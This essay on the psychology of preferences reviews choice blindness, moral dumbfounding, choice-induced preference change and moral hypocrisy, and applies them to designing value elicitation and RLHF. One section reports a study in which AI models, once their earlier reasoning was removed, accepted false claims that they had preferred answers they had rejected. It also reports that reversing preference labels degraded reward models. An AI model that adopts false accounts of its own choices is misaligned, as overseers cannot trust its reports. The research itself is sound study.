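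Weak preferences also explain part of the effect. In the moral survey, people corrected more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. But they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9, and people who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Among people who called themselves politically active, those who had rated issues in the news noticed more reversals at the time than those who had rated general principles. Having argued about the particular question before may help.

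Detection rates also vary widely between experiments. Participants noticed 40.5% of 264 altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which concludes that forgetting alone does not explain the effect. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of their altered questionnaire answers, usually assuming they had misread something. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains, so the effect is well established even though no single detection rate is typical.

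Politeness could keep a participant quiet, but it does less to explain why she would go on to argue for the opposite view with the right degree of conviction. A better explanation may be that she trusts the record. She sees her own mark beside a statement, the experimenter says "so you do agree that…", and she has no reason to suspect that someone has used glue to alter the form. It is quite sensible for her to assume that the form is right and her memory wrong, but less sensible to rely on the explanation she then gives, because she took the view she is explaining from the form.

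### Swapped ratings of AI answers

People who rate chatbots' answers for RLHF also make quick choices between options they may not care about. In a preprint of March 2026, a researcher working alone tested whether they would notice if their choice was swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a training dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. After four of the comparisons, the researcher showed participants the answer they had just rejected, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify this in writing. They could no longer see the answer they had actually chosen.

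In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), participants did not say that anything was wrong. But the researcher also traced what each justification referred to, and those results are more mixed.

| Content of the justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the answer shown is not the one she selected | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the answer she had really selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
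| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications in the third row are clear confabulations. One person praised a clear list of steps that was in the swapped answer but not in the one she had originally chosen. The 69 in the second row look more like honest reasons from people who barely read the new page. One of these people praised the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was in the answer she had originally chosen. A developer would learn almost nothing from the vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", even without a swap.

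The 91% may be too high for other reasons. AI models classified the justifications, although the researcher checked how they had traced the content. The models counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the answer was not hers, so someone who merely criticised the answer on the screen counted as having missed it. The stated margin of error, 86% to 94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent, though each person contributed four. Professional rating platforms also often keep both answers in view, usually without asking for a justification. The study is a small preprint that nobody has yet replicated, so we cannot use it to estimate how many swaps professional raters would miss.

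The participant's first click recorded her actual choice, so a missed swap doesn't put a false rating into the training data either. But the experiment suggests that raters reviewing their earlier answers, for example, would be poor at catching false ratings that got in another way.

The same researcher tested how much harm false ratings do. Anthropic's collection has 160,800 training comparisons, each labelled with the answer that a rater preferred. The researcher reversed the labels on a random share of them and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the larger model's gap took reversing 32.6%. But a standard measure of accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher, fell by only 2.5 percentage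 points with 20% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the check misses the damage. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins in 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 64%, of the data, and the fitted reward difference falls to about 0.57. The reward model now predicts a much weaker preference for A, but it still ranks A first, and the check measures only the ranking.

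With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers worked no better than picking one at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This is to be expected, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Reversing 10% to 30% of the labels matters more in practice, because a developer could easily miss the problem. Even before any reversals, many labels in Anthropic's dataset were open to dispute, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

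Replacing human raters with AI models would not necessarily help. The researcher told 15 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. The rate at which they accepted this false report was near zero while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but rose to over 50% when that reasoning was removed. The models seem to have compared the claim with the text of the conversation rather than with any lasting preference.

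### Judgements without reasons

In choice blindness experiments, people give reasons for a choice they did not make. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for something like the reverse, in which people keep a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it.

In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while on holiday abroad. They use contraception, and nobody is harmed. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, the experimenter rejected every reason a participant gave. If she said a child might be born with a disability, he reminded her about the contraception. At first 80% of participants said Julie and Mark had done wrong, and by the end 68% still would not say it was all right. Haidt concluded that moral judgements come mostly from intuition and that people look for reasons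 afterwards.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that for almost two decades the evidence for moral dumbfounding rested on one unpublished experiment with 30 participants. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the participants had reasons that the experimenters did not credit. When Royzman and colleagues offered people possible reasons based on harm or on breaking a moral norm, people readily endorsed them. Once the researchers excluded those people, dumbfounding almost disappeared. Only 14 people had no supporting reason, and 3 of them disapproved of what Julie and Mark did, according to a quotation from the paper in *lecture 03 handout*, from a course on moral psychology.

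A participant can also reasonably doubt the story. No harm follows in it, but Julie and Mark could not have known that beforehand, and we don't usually excuse a drunk driver because he got home safely. And "incest is wrong in itself" is a reason, even if nothing further supports it. Any chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and the interviewer could have dumbfounded most people by asking why suffering is bad.

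Royzman's method has a problem too, because someone who picks a reason from a list may not have had it in mind when she judged, and endorsing it may be one more justification after the fact. In later experiments, McHugh and colleagues used stricter rules for deciding who had a reason. They estimate that the rate of false exclusions, in which people are wrongly removed as having reasons, was 50% under Royzman's rules and less than 10% under their own. Some people were still dumbfounded under the stricter rules, and neither harm nor norms could account for their answers. McHugh and colleagues also stopped counting statements such as "it's just wrong" as signs of dumbfounding, because they might express a norm. They now count a person as dumbfounded only if she chooses the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason."

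Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. McHugh and colleagues think it arises because people learn to class taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing why. If so, a person's inability to give a reason for a judgement is little evidence of how firmly she holds it. The designer of an idealisation procedure has to choose between discarding every judgement she cannot defend, which would remove some of her most stable ones, and keeping them all, which would preserve any prejudice she has never had to explain. Asking her for more reasons won't settle that choice.

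### What stated reasons are still good for

A designer can treat a stated reason as a guess about causes and test it. If the traveller says that she chose Cardiff because it is near the sea, he can offer her pairs of otherwise similar cities, only one of which is near the sea. If being near the sea makes no difference to her choices, it probably had little to do with her choice of Cardiff. This takes more questions, but he can use her stated reason to decide which ones to ask.

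Reasons can also show what a person is willing to stand by. Nobody in the stockings experiment would have defended choosing a pair because it was on the right, and Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who knew about the effect of position would try to overcome it. The participants were wrong about what caused their choices, but their explanations did show that they accepted quality, and not position, as a relevant consideration. A designer who has to decide whether an influence on someone's choices is a mistake can use such explanations to judge it by that person's standards rather than his own.

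The moral survey shows how easily a designer could be misled about this too. People defended positions that were attributed to them only because a strip of paper had altered the survey, at least for as long as the conversation lasted. A designer would do better to ask again on another day, without showing the earlier answer, and to give more weight to reasons the person repeats. The designer should also record the person's choice before asking for an explanation, because people who defend a swapped option sometimes come to like it more.

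## How justifying a choice changes the preference

A person who explains why she chose a face she had rejected may pick that face the next time she sees the pair. If explaining a choice can change a preference, a designer who asks people for their reasons may alter the preference he is trying to measure. How much this should worry him depends on how large the change is. Psychologists' estimates of its size have fallen since 2010, when two researchers showed that the field's standard experiment could appear to show a change even if nobody's preferences had changed.

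The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Suppose our traveller books Cardiff and gives up Bangkok. Everything she likes about Bangkok and dislikes about Cardiff now conflicts with what she has done. According to the theory, this conflict is unpleasant, and she gets rid of it by revising whatever is easiest to revise. Cancelling the booking would cost her money, so it is easier to decide that she never liked the heat. She therefore comes to like Cardiff more and Bangkok less. But she could also tell herself that one holiday hardly matters, or that her sister talked her into it, and then she would not need to change her mind about either city.

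Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same change without assuming that she feels any discomfort. On his account, she notices that she chose Cardiff and concludes, as an observer would, that she must like it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar when they explain their choices.

### A change that appears without a change of mind

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call the combined change the spread, and for more than 50 years they kept finding it in this "free-choice" experiment, even with amnesic patients.

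Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that a spread can appear even if everyone's preferences stay fixed. Suppose the traveller gives Cardiff and Bangkok 6 out of 10 each, but if she rated them many times, Cardiff would average 6.5 and Bangkok 5.5. When she has to choose, she takes Cardiff because she likes it more. When she rates the cities again, our best forecast is 6.5 for Cardiff and 5.5 for Bangkok. We expect the gap to grow from 0 to 1 because her first ratings were slightly off, not because choosing Cardiff made her like it more. The experimenter learns from her choice only which rating to expect to rise.

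She may sometimes choose the city she likes less. If she picks Cardiff 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a difference of 1, the spread averages +1 in those cases and −1 in the other 27%, so the overall average is 0.46. In this example, the false effect shrinks as her choices become noisier but disappears only if she chooses at random.

Adding a control group of people who rate twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. About a quarter of choosers pick the item they had rated lower, and researchers commonly dropped these people before comparing the groups. They were then comparing only the choosers whose choice agreed with their first rating with everybody in the control group.

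Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds, who seemed to like three items equally. The children chose between two of them, then between the one they had rejected and the third. They took the rejected item only 37% of the time. The experimenters had expected 50%, so they concluded that rejecting the item had made the children like it less. But a child with slight preferences among items A, B and C could rank them in six orders. If she takes A over B, three of those orders are unlikely, and C is above B in two of the three that remain. She would therefore take B about 33% of the time even if her preferences stayed fixed, so the 37% result doesn't require that the children's preferences changed.

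To measure the false effect directly, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them between the two rankings and half after both. The spread averaged 2.20 places for people who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for people who chose afterwards, even though the second group had no choice to react to when they ranked the prints again. A difference this small could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 100 people made the same choice knowing they would get the print they picked. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

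Chen and Risen also offered a proof that, under mild assumptions, fixed preferences always produce a positive spread. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) refuted the proof with a model that meets the assumptions but can produce a negative spread. The spread can be negative because a high rating is partly due to chance. If the traveller first rates one city 8 and another 6, the gap will tend to narrow when she rates them again, which reduces the spread if she chooses the city she rated 8. Chen and Risen's claim does hold when the two initial ratings are identical, as with Cardiff and Bangkok. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should abandon the traditional experiment, but think its consistently positive results probably reflect something real.

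### The size of the effect

One way to avoid the artefact is to compare people who choose before the second rating with people who choose after it, as Chen and Risen did. Another is to make sure the choice cannot reflect the person's preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

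Izuma and Murayama combined this experiment with three others that had adequate controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the research. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) analysed 43 studies free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total. They estimated an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no sign that the selective publication of positive results explained it.

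An effect of 0.40 is real but modest. If we picked one person at random from a group whose preferences the choice could have affected and one from a group whose preferences it could not, the first person would show the larger spread about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference in Chen and Risen's second experiment was similar in size, at about 0.38 standard deviations, or one place in a ranking of 15. For example, the chosen print might rise by an extra half a place and the rejected one fall by an extra half a place.

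Some kinds of preference may not change even this much. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports that a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk found no support for the effect. Perhaps a gamble with stated odds is harder to reinterpret than a painting or a city. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. One research team retested its participants after three years, but Izuma and Murayama note that the team did not report a significant difference from the control condition at that point.

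### Arguing for higher tuition fees

In a procedure called induced compliance, dissonance researchers have people argue against their own opinion. For example, students write in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to begin. Dissonance theorists predicted that students who felt free to refuse would come to support the policy more, because they could not blame the experimenter for what they had written.

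Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment that had 10 people in each condition and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. They added a group who wrote about other topics that a university committee might look into. In nearly all the laboratories, the unpopular policy was a fee increase.

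| Average | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to write | Wrote about other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreement with the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

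The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions (−0.03). Students who had argued for the policy under free choice agreed with it more than students who had written about other topics, by about half a point (0.26 standard deviations). They still clearly opposed it, with an average of 2.60 out of 9. Their opinions had shifted by one point since the earlier survey, but nearly half of that shift also appeared among students who had not argued for the policy.

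Earlier researchers often excluded participants who refused to write or who argued for their own side. These participants probably had the strongest opinions, so excluding them could make people seem easier to persuade than they are. Vaidis and colleagues kept such participants in their main analysis and found much the same results without them.

Students who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But the conflict doesn't seem to have driven the change, because the students who felt it most agreed least with the policy afterwards. They may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. This evidence does not rule out dissonance, since students reported their feelings only after giving their opinions, and those who had already changed their minds may have remembered less conflict. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a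 reply to commentaries on the replication, says that underpowered studies are widespread in dissonance research and raises substantial concerns about the reliability of induced compliance.

If thinking of arguments is enough to change people's opinions, a designer who asks the traveller for reasons may change her opinion even if she feels no discomfort. Telling her she is free not to answer would not prevent this.

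### Preferences after a swapped choice

Choice blindness experiments test the effect of a choice more directly, because the experimenter decides at random which choices to swap. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. They explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped, and then chose from every pair again. They picked the face they had first chosen in 93.3% of the pairs they had explained without a swap, but in only 56.6% of the swapped pairs.

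At the end, participants rated each face separately. The face they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points more than the other on a 10-point scale without a swap, but only 0.2 points more after one. Most of this difference came from higher ratings for the face they had originally rejected. The effect was 0.73 standard deviations, nearly twice the average for ordinary choices. But the statistical tests treat 240 judgements from 40 people as if they were independent, so the estimate is less precise than it looks. Johansson and colleagues also took all the measurements within one session, when participants may still have remembered "choosing" a face and wanted to be consistent.

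People who missed a swap stuck to their original choice 43.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for those who noticed. Believing the false record may not explain the whole difference, because someone with a weak preference may be more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the next time anyway. Chen and Risen found much the same problem in the free-choice experiment. The 56.6% for all swaps is a safer figure, because it includes both groups and the experimenter swapped pairs at random.

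Political opinions can also change after a swap. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered some of people's answers to political questions, first with 140 participants and then with another 232. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Overall, their opinions moved towards the altered answers, and some of this change remained a week later.

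The change was considerably larger among people who had given arguments. Both groups had seen a false record of their opinions, so the difference between them is better evidence about the effect of justification than anything in the free-choice experiments. It also weakens the safeguard of asking the traveller again a few days later without showing her the earlier answer, because the designer may still be measuring the effect of her earlier explanation.

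### Whether rationalising makes preferences worse

*Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, gives designers a reason not to treat every such change as contamination. People act partly from habit, instinct and social norms, which Cushman argues can carry useful information even though nobody reasoned their way to them. Suppose the traveller has gone to the seaside every summer since childhood, purely out of habit. If somebody asks her why, she may say that the sea helps her relax. She had never thought about this, so it isn't why she went, but the habit may have lasted because those holidays did her good. If so, her explanation gives her a true belief that she can use elsewhere, such as when choosing between Brighton and Birmingham.

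Cushman calls such explanations a useful fiction. He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method that works out an agent's goals from its behaviour. But the traveller is working out her own goals, and may then adopt them.

Critics replied in the same journal. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued in *Rationalization Is Irrational and Self-Serving, but Useful* that people reduce dissonance to protect their view of themselves as competent, moral and consistent. If he is right, the traveller will tend to adopt reasons that flatter her, whether or not they fit her habits. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka suggested in *Rationalization May Improve Predictability Rather Than Accuracy* that the main benefit is social, because other people cooperate more easily with someone whose behaviour they can predict. A false reason would also bring her this benefit if she stuck to it. Dahl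 and Waltzer doubted in *Rationalization Is Rare, Reasoning Is Pervasive* that people rationalise often, and argued that the evidence is confined to choices between comparable options.

The swapped faces are a hard case for Cushman. Someone who comes to like the face she rejected is not learning from her instincts, because they led her to choose the other one. He could reply that such tricks are rare in everyday life, and that rationalising may still improve people's beliefs on the whole. This seems fair, but it means that the value of a rationalised preference depends on what caused the act. A designer has some reason to keep a preference that the traveller formed by explaining 30 years of seaside holidays, but none to keep one that she formed by explaining why she took the right-hand pair of stockings, even though both explanations may sound equally sensible.

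### Two orders of questions, two sets of values

Suppose the traveller likes Cardiff and Bangkok about equally, and a designer asks her to choose between them and explain her choice before she rates 20 other cities. If he mentions the price first, she picks Cardiff and says she hates long flights. If he shows her a photograph of a beach first, she picks Bangkok and says she needs the sun. Her explanation may then affect her ratings, so that she puts Brighton above Seville in the first case and Seville above Brighton in the second. Either set could be perfectly consistent, so the designer would have no sign that he could have obtained the other. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* notes that researchers who predict people's choices from their past choices rarely discuss their assumption that choice patterns are stable.

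Given the size of the measured effects, the two sets of values are probably not far apart. If explaining a choice moves a rating by half a point, it can reverse the order of two cities she would otherwise rate 6.2 and 6.0, but not two she would rate 8 and 4. The designer would probably still identify her favourite and least favourite cities, and make most of his mistakes among cities she likes about equally. The effects might build up over a long interview if each explanation influenced the next, but none of these experiments measured that.

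Close calls can still matter a good deal, because a designer learns most from questions whose answers he cannot predict. They matter in RLHF too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, which reports the experiments with swapped ratings of chatbots' answers, Wu (2026) also reversed 30% of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing the labels on pairs of answers with the closest rewards nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Wu did not test whether justifying a swapped answer changed raters' later preferences. If it did, it might also affect their later ratings.

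Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they commit to an answer. This would stop them from inventing criteria to fit a choice they had already made, though thinking about criteria might itself change what they prefer. Asking for all the reasons at the end is simpler. A designer who wants to know how much giving reasons affects the answers can ask half of the participants for their reasons earlier and compare the two groups, much as Chen and Risen did with choices. This would tell him the average effect, but not the effect on the traveller, who cannot answer in both orders without remembering what she said the first time. He would also have to decide whether he wants the values she had before or after she explained herself.

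## Judging oneself by softer standards than others

People often recommend standards they don't follow, or apply standards more strictly to others than to themselves. This may be a problem for a designer who uses the traveller's meta-preferences, such as her wish to care less about impressing her colleagues, to choose between two versions of her preferences.

People use the word "hypocrisy" for several kinds of behaviour that a designer should treat differently. Suppose the traveller says that people should fly less.

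- Failing a standard she holds: she flies to Bangkok, thinks she shouldn't have, and regrets it.
- Professing a standard she doesn't hold: she says it because her friends do, and wouldn't care if everyone flew twice as much.
- Applying a standard unequally: she criticises a colleague's flight to Bangkok and excuses her own.
- Deceiving herself: she sincerely believes that she hardly ever flies, although she took six flights last year. This can accompany any of the other kinds.

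Psychologists usually reserve the term "moral hypocrisy" for people who profess a standard, or hold others to it, while exempting themselves. If the traveller tried to fly less and failed, that is no reason to doubt that she cares about flying less. But if she was only agreeing with her friends to be polite, a machine that enforced the standard would keep her at home because of something she said out of politeness.

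### A coin toss that nobody checks

The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues ran three small experiments with 80 female students to find out whether people want to be fair or only to look fair (*In a Very Different Voice*, 1997). *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure.

1. The experimenter asks the participant to divide two tasks between herself and someone she will never meet. One task is easy and can earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize. The other is dull and earns nothing.
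2. He tells her that the other person won't know that anybody chose.
3. In some versions, he adds that earlier participants thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and hands her a coin she may use.
4. He leaves her alone to decide.

In the first experiment, which had no coin and no mention of fairness, 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task. Afterwards, they rated the morality of their choice at only 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right). When the experimenters offered a coin, half of the participants flipped it. Nine of the ten who didn't flip took the better task, as did nine of the ten who flipped. A fair coin would favour the person flipping it that often only about 1% of the time.

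If the coin favoured the other person in five of the ten tosses, four of those five participants, or 80%, ignored it. The same share took the better task in the first experiment. With so few people the match is partly luck, but the coin doesn't seem to have made anyone much fairer. It did make them feel better about their choice. Those who took the better task after flipping rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who didn't flip.

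Some of the flippers had won honestly, which could explain the high ratings. In later experiments, published in 2002, Batson and his colleagues secretly watched the toss. According to Sie, people who flipped the coin and then ignored the result still rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who didn't flip.

In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson's group tested two explanations for how the flippers managed this. The first was that they misread the toss, for instance by deciding afterwards which side meant what. The researchers labelled the two sides of the coin, but the outcome was just as unfair. The second was that the flippers avoided comparing what they had done with the standard they had accepted. To make them compare, the researchers hung a mirror in the room, because earlier experiments had found that people cheat less when they can see themselves. With the mirror there,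 the flippers no longer got the better task more often than chance. Among those who didn't flip, the share who took the better task fell to 62%.

But in a further experiment, the mirror led to less moral behaviour when the experimenter hadn't mentioned fairness beforehand. People brought their standard into line with what they did. When asked what the most moral choice was, four participants said it was to take the better task themselves, an answer Batson's group had not heard in earlier experiments. Five said that no choice was morally right, three favoured a random method, and three said that the other person should have the better task.

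A designer therefore can't assume that making a person examine her own conduct will reveal her real standard. If he asks the traveller what she thinks about flying and then shows her last year's bookings, she may resolve to fly less, but if he shows her the bookings before asking, she may decide that flying is not so bad.

These groups were small, and a related finding did not replicate in a larger study. Researchers reported in 2008 that students who had just recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who had recalled ten books, apparently because they cheated less. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 direct replications with 5,786 participants and did not find the reduction. A mirror is a different kind of reminder, but I would not base a method of extracting values on it without a test of that size.

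Sie has a more basic objection: it isn't clear the participants did anything wrong. If two people kneel to help a stranger and both see a bracelet on the pavement at the same moment, they may well feel that each has an equal claim to it. If one of them sees it before the other arrives, few people would say she must toss a coin. Batson's participants were more like the person who got there first, until the experimenter brought up fairness. They then agreed to a principle that they don't follow in ordinary life and perhaps needn't. If Sie is right, the designer would be mistaken to record that principle as one of their values, since his own question prompted them to agree to it.

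### Milder verdicts on one's own conduct

In 2007 the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno compared people's verdicts on themselves with their verdicts on others, whereas Batson had compared what people did with what they called moral. Participants could give themselves a 10-minute survey and picture puzzle and leave someone else with 45 minutes of logic puzzles and other tedious work, or let a random procedure decide. About 88% gave themselves the easy task, according to the psychologists' university, Northeastern University (2007). They rated the fairness of their choice at 4 out of 7, while people who watched a stranger make the same choice rated it at 3, according to Jones (2011).

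The gap can't be explained by the kind of selection that misled researchers in the free-choice experiment. The people who judged themselves had all taken the easy task, while those who judged a stranger presumably included a few who would have used the random procedure. But if everyone else had given the stranger a 4, the fair-minded 12% would have needed to give ratings below zero to bring the average down to 3.

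Valdesolo and DeSteno also found that people were as lenient towards someone who shared a trivial, made-up trait with them as they were towards themselves, but with only 76 participants, this was weak evidence. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans, divided into "overestimators" and "underestimators" of the number of dots on a screen. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants who had taken the easy task generally thought that members of the other group had acted just as fairly as they had. Only those who identified strongly with their group favoured its members. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2007 study and as a failed one.

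The online tasks took 8 and 20 minutes, so participants who chose selfishly did less harm and may have had less to excuse. But Robertson and colleagues did find a double standard when the groups were real. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans judged the same choice to be less fair when a member of the other party made it, although the task, dividing up puzzles, had nothing to do with politics.

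Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2008 experiment matters more for idealisation. They had some participants hold a random string of digits in mind while judging. Participants without digits to remember again judged their own selfish choice to be fairer than a stranger's, but those holding the digits in mind judged both equally unfair (Northeastern University, 2008). The researchers concluded that people react equally badly to both choices at first, then reason their way to a milder verdict on themselves. Holding the digits in mind left participants too little attention for this reasoning.

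Most proposals for idealising values assume that more reflection brings a person closer to what she really values. If Valdesolo and DeSteno are right, it can also give her time to find excuses. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), suspected that reflection sometimes improves people's conduct and sometimes only strengthens their rationalisations. He had once thought it mostly helps, but studying how ethics professors behave made him doubt it.

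Reflection can also reveal a real difference between two cases. Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out that calling someone a hypocrite implies that she applies different standards to essentially identical cases, and argue that she may not see them as identical. The traveller knows that she flew to visit a sick aunt, but knows only that her colleague flew. Her milder verdict on herself may be right, and she would be milder about him too if she learned that he had flown for the same reason. A designer can check by giving her the same information about both trips. If she still excuses only herself, the designer has better grounds for calling it a double standard.

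The 2008 result has some later support, though no direct replication. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), 150 Chinese students rated how acceptable various misdeeds were, some committed by themselves and some by others. Those who had memorised easy strings such as "3333333" were on average 0.50 points more lenient towards themselves than towards others, compared with 0.03 points for those who had memorised harder strings such as "f594jn8". A third group, who had first done a tiring task of naming the colours of words that spelled out different colours, were 1.01 points more lenient towards themselves.

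The differences from the control group are about 1.5 standard deviations in each direction, which is suspiciously large. Participants given the hard strings reported only slightly more interference with their reading than those given the easy strings (2.9 against 2.1 out of 7), and I would be surprised if such a slight distraction removed nearly all of a double standard. The theory behind the tiring task, that self-control runs down with use, also did badly when 23 laboratories tested it together in 2016. I take the experiment as weak support for the effect of mental load and as no reason to think that tired people are more hypocritical.

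### Good deeds as permission for bad ones

How leniently people judge themselves can also depend on what they have just done. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people given a chance to reject sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. Psychologists call this moral licensing. If it is common, the traveller's choices depend on her recent good deeds, and a designer who watches her after she has donated to charity will underrate her concern for others.

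The evidence for moral licensing has weakened over time. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites a 2015 meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and another by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, that found stronger effects in Western samples. But researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, which gave effects of 0.18 and −0.05 (practically none). They thought the first figure might be too high and the second too low. Three attempts to repeat two well-known experiments from 2009 had already failed. In the original experiments, people who had described themselves in flattering words gave less to charity in one and cooperated less in an environmental decision in the other.

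A larger analysis may explain why the results disagree. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and groups them by whether anyone could see what participants did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when somebody was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. The data for unobserved participants were about nine times more probable if licensing doesn't occur in private than if it does. This would explain why many online experiments found no effect.

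Experiments with an observer probably differ from those without one in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that being watched causes the difference. *Revisiting moral licensing*, a replication of Monin and Miller's experiment whose plan reviewers approved in advance, set out to test whether licensing is related to how much people worry about their reputation.

If observation does matter, people seem to use good deeds to build up credit with an audience, and a designer who interviews the traveller is an audience. After telling him how much she cares about the climate, the traveller may feel freer to book the flight in front of him than she would at home. The designer could reduce the problem by letting her choose in private and on a different day.

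### Reminding people of their own lapses

In an induced-hypocrisy experiment, researchers have people recommend a standard in public, then remind them of times they broke it. Elliot Aronson, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone introduced the method in 1991. They had students record a speech urging younger people to use condoms, and asked some of them to recall times they had not used condoms themselves. Those students reported the strongest intention to use condoms in future.

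In a 1994 follow-up by Stone and colleagues, students could buy condoms cheaply at the end of the session. Of those who had both made the speech and recalled their lapses, 83% bought some, compared with 33% of those who had only made the speech and 50% of those who had only recalled their lapses. The researchers explained this by dissonance. A student can't undo her past lapses or easily take back what she has just said on camera, so the easiest thing to change is her future behaviour.

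With 18 students in each group, the percentages are very uncertain. But a 2019 meta-analysis of three decades of such experiments, by Daniel Priolo and colleagues, found that the method changes intentions and behaviour on average. A Chinese study from 2026, *似德非德,何以育德?*, used a similar method to test for double standards. It selected people who considered it important to be moral and had them recall and analyse their own past misdeeds. The participants then decided how much of 15 yuan to take, either for themselves or for another person, with the rest going to charity. Those who had thought about their misdeeds in order to improve themselves took no more for themselves than for others, as far as the researchers could detect.

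In both induced hypocrisy and Batson's successful mirror experiment, people consider the standard before they look at themselves. This suggests that many people care about a standard enough to act on it once they can't avoid the comparison. It does not show that they would follow the standard if they faced their own conduct first. Buying condoms once also does not show that a student will use them.

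### Whether the value is the standard or the conduct

When a person says she holds a standard but breaks it, her words and actions give a designer conflicting evidence about her values. Which he should believe depends on why she broke it.

She may suffer from weakness of will. She wants to fly less but gives in when she sees a cheap ticket. In that case, her standard reflects what she values, her conduct is a mistake by that standard, and a machine that serves her should help her resist cheap tickets.

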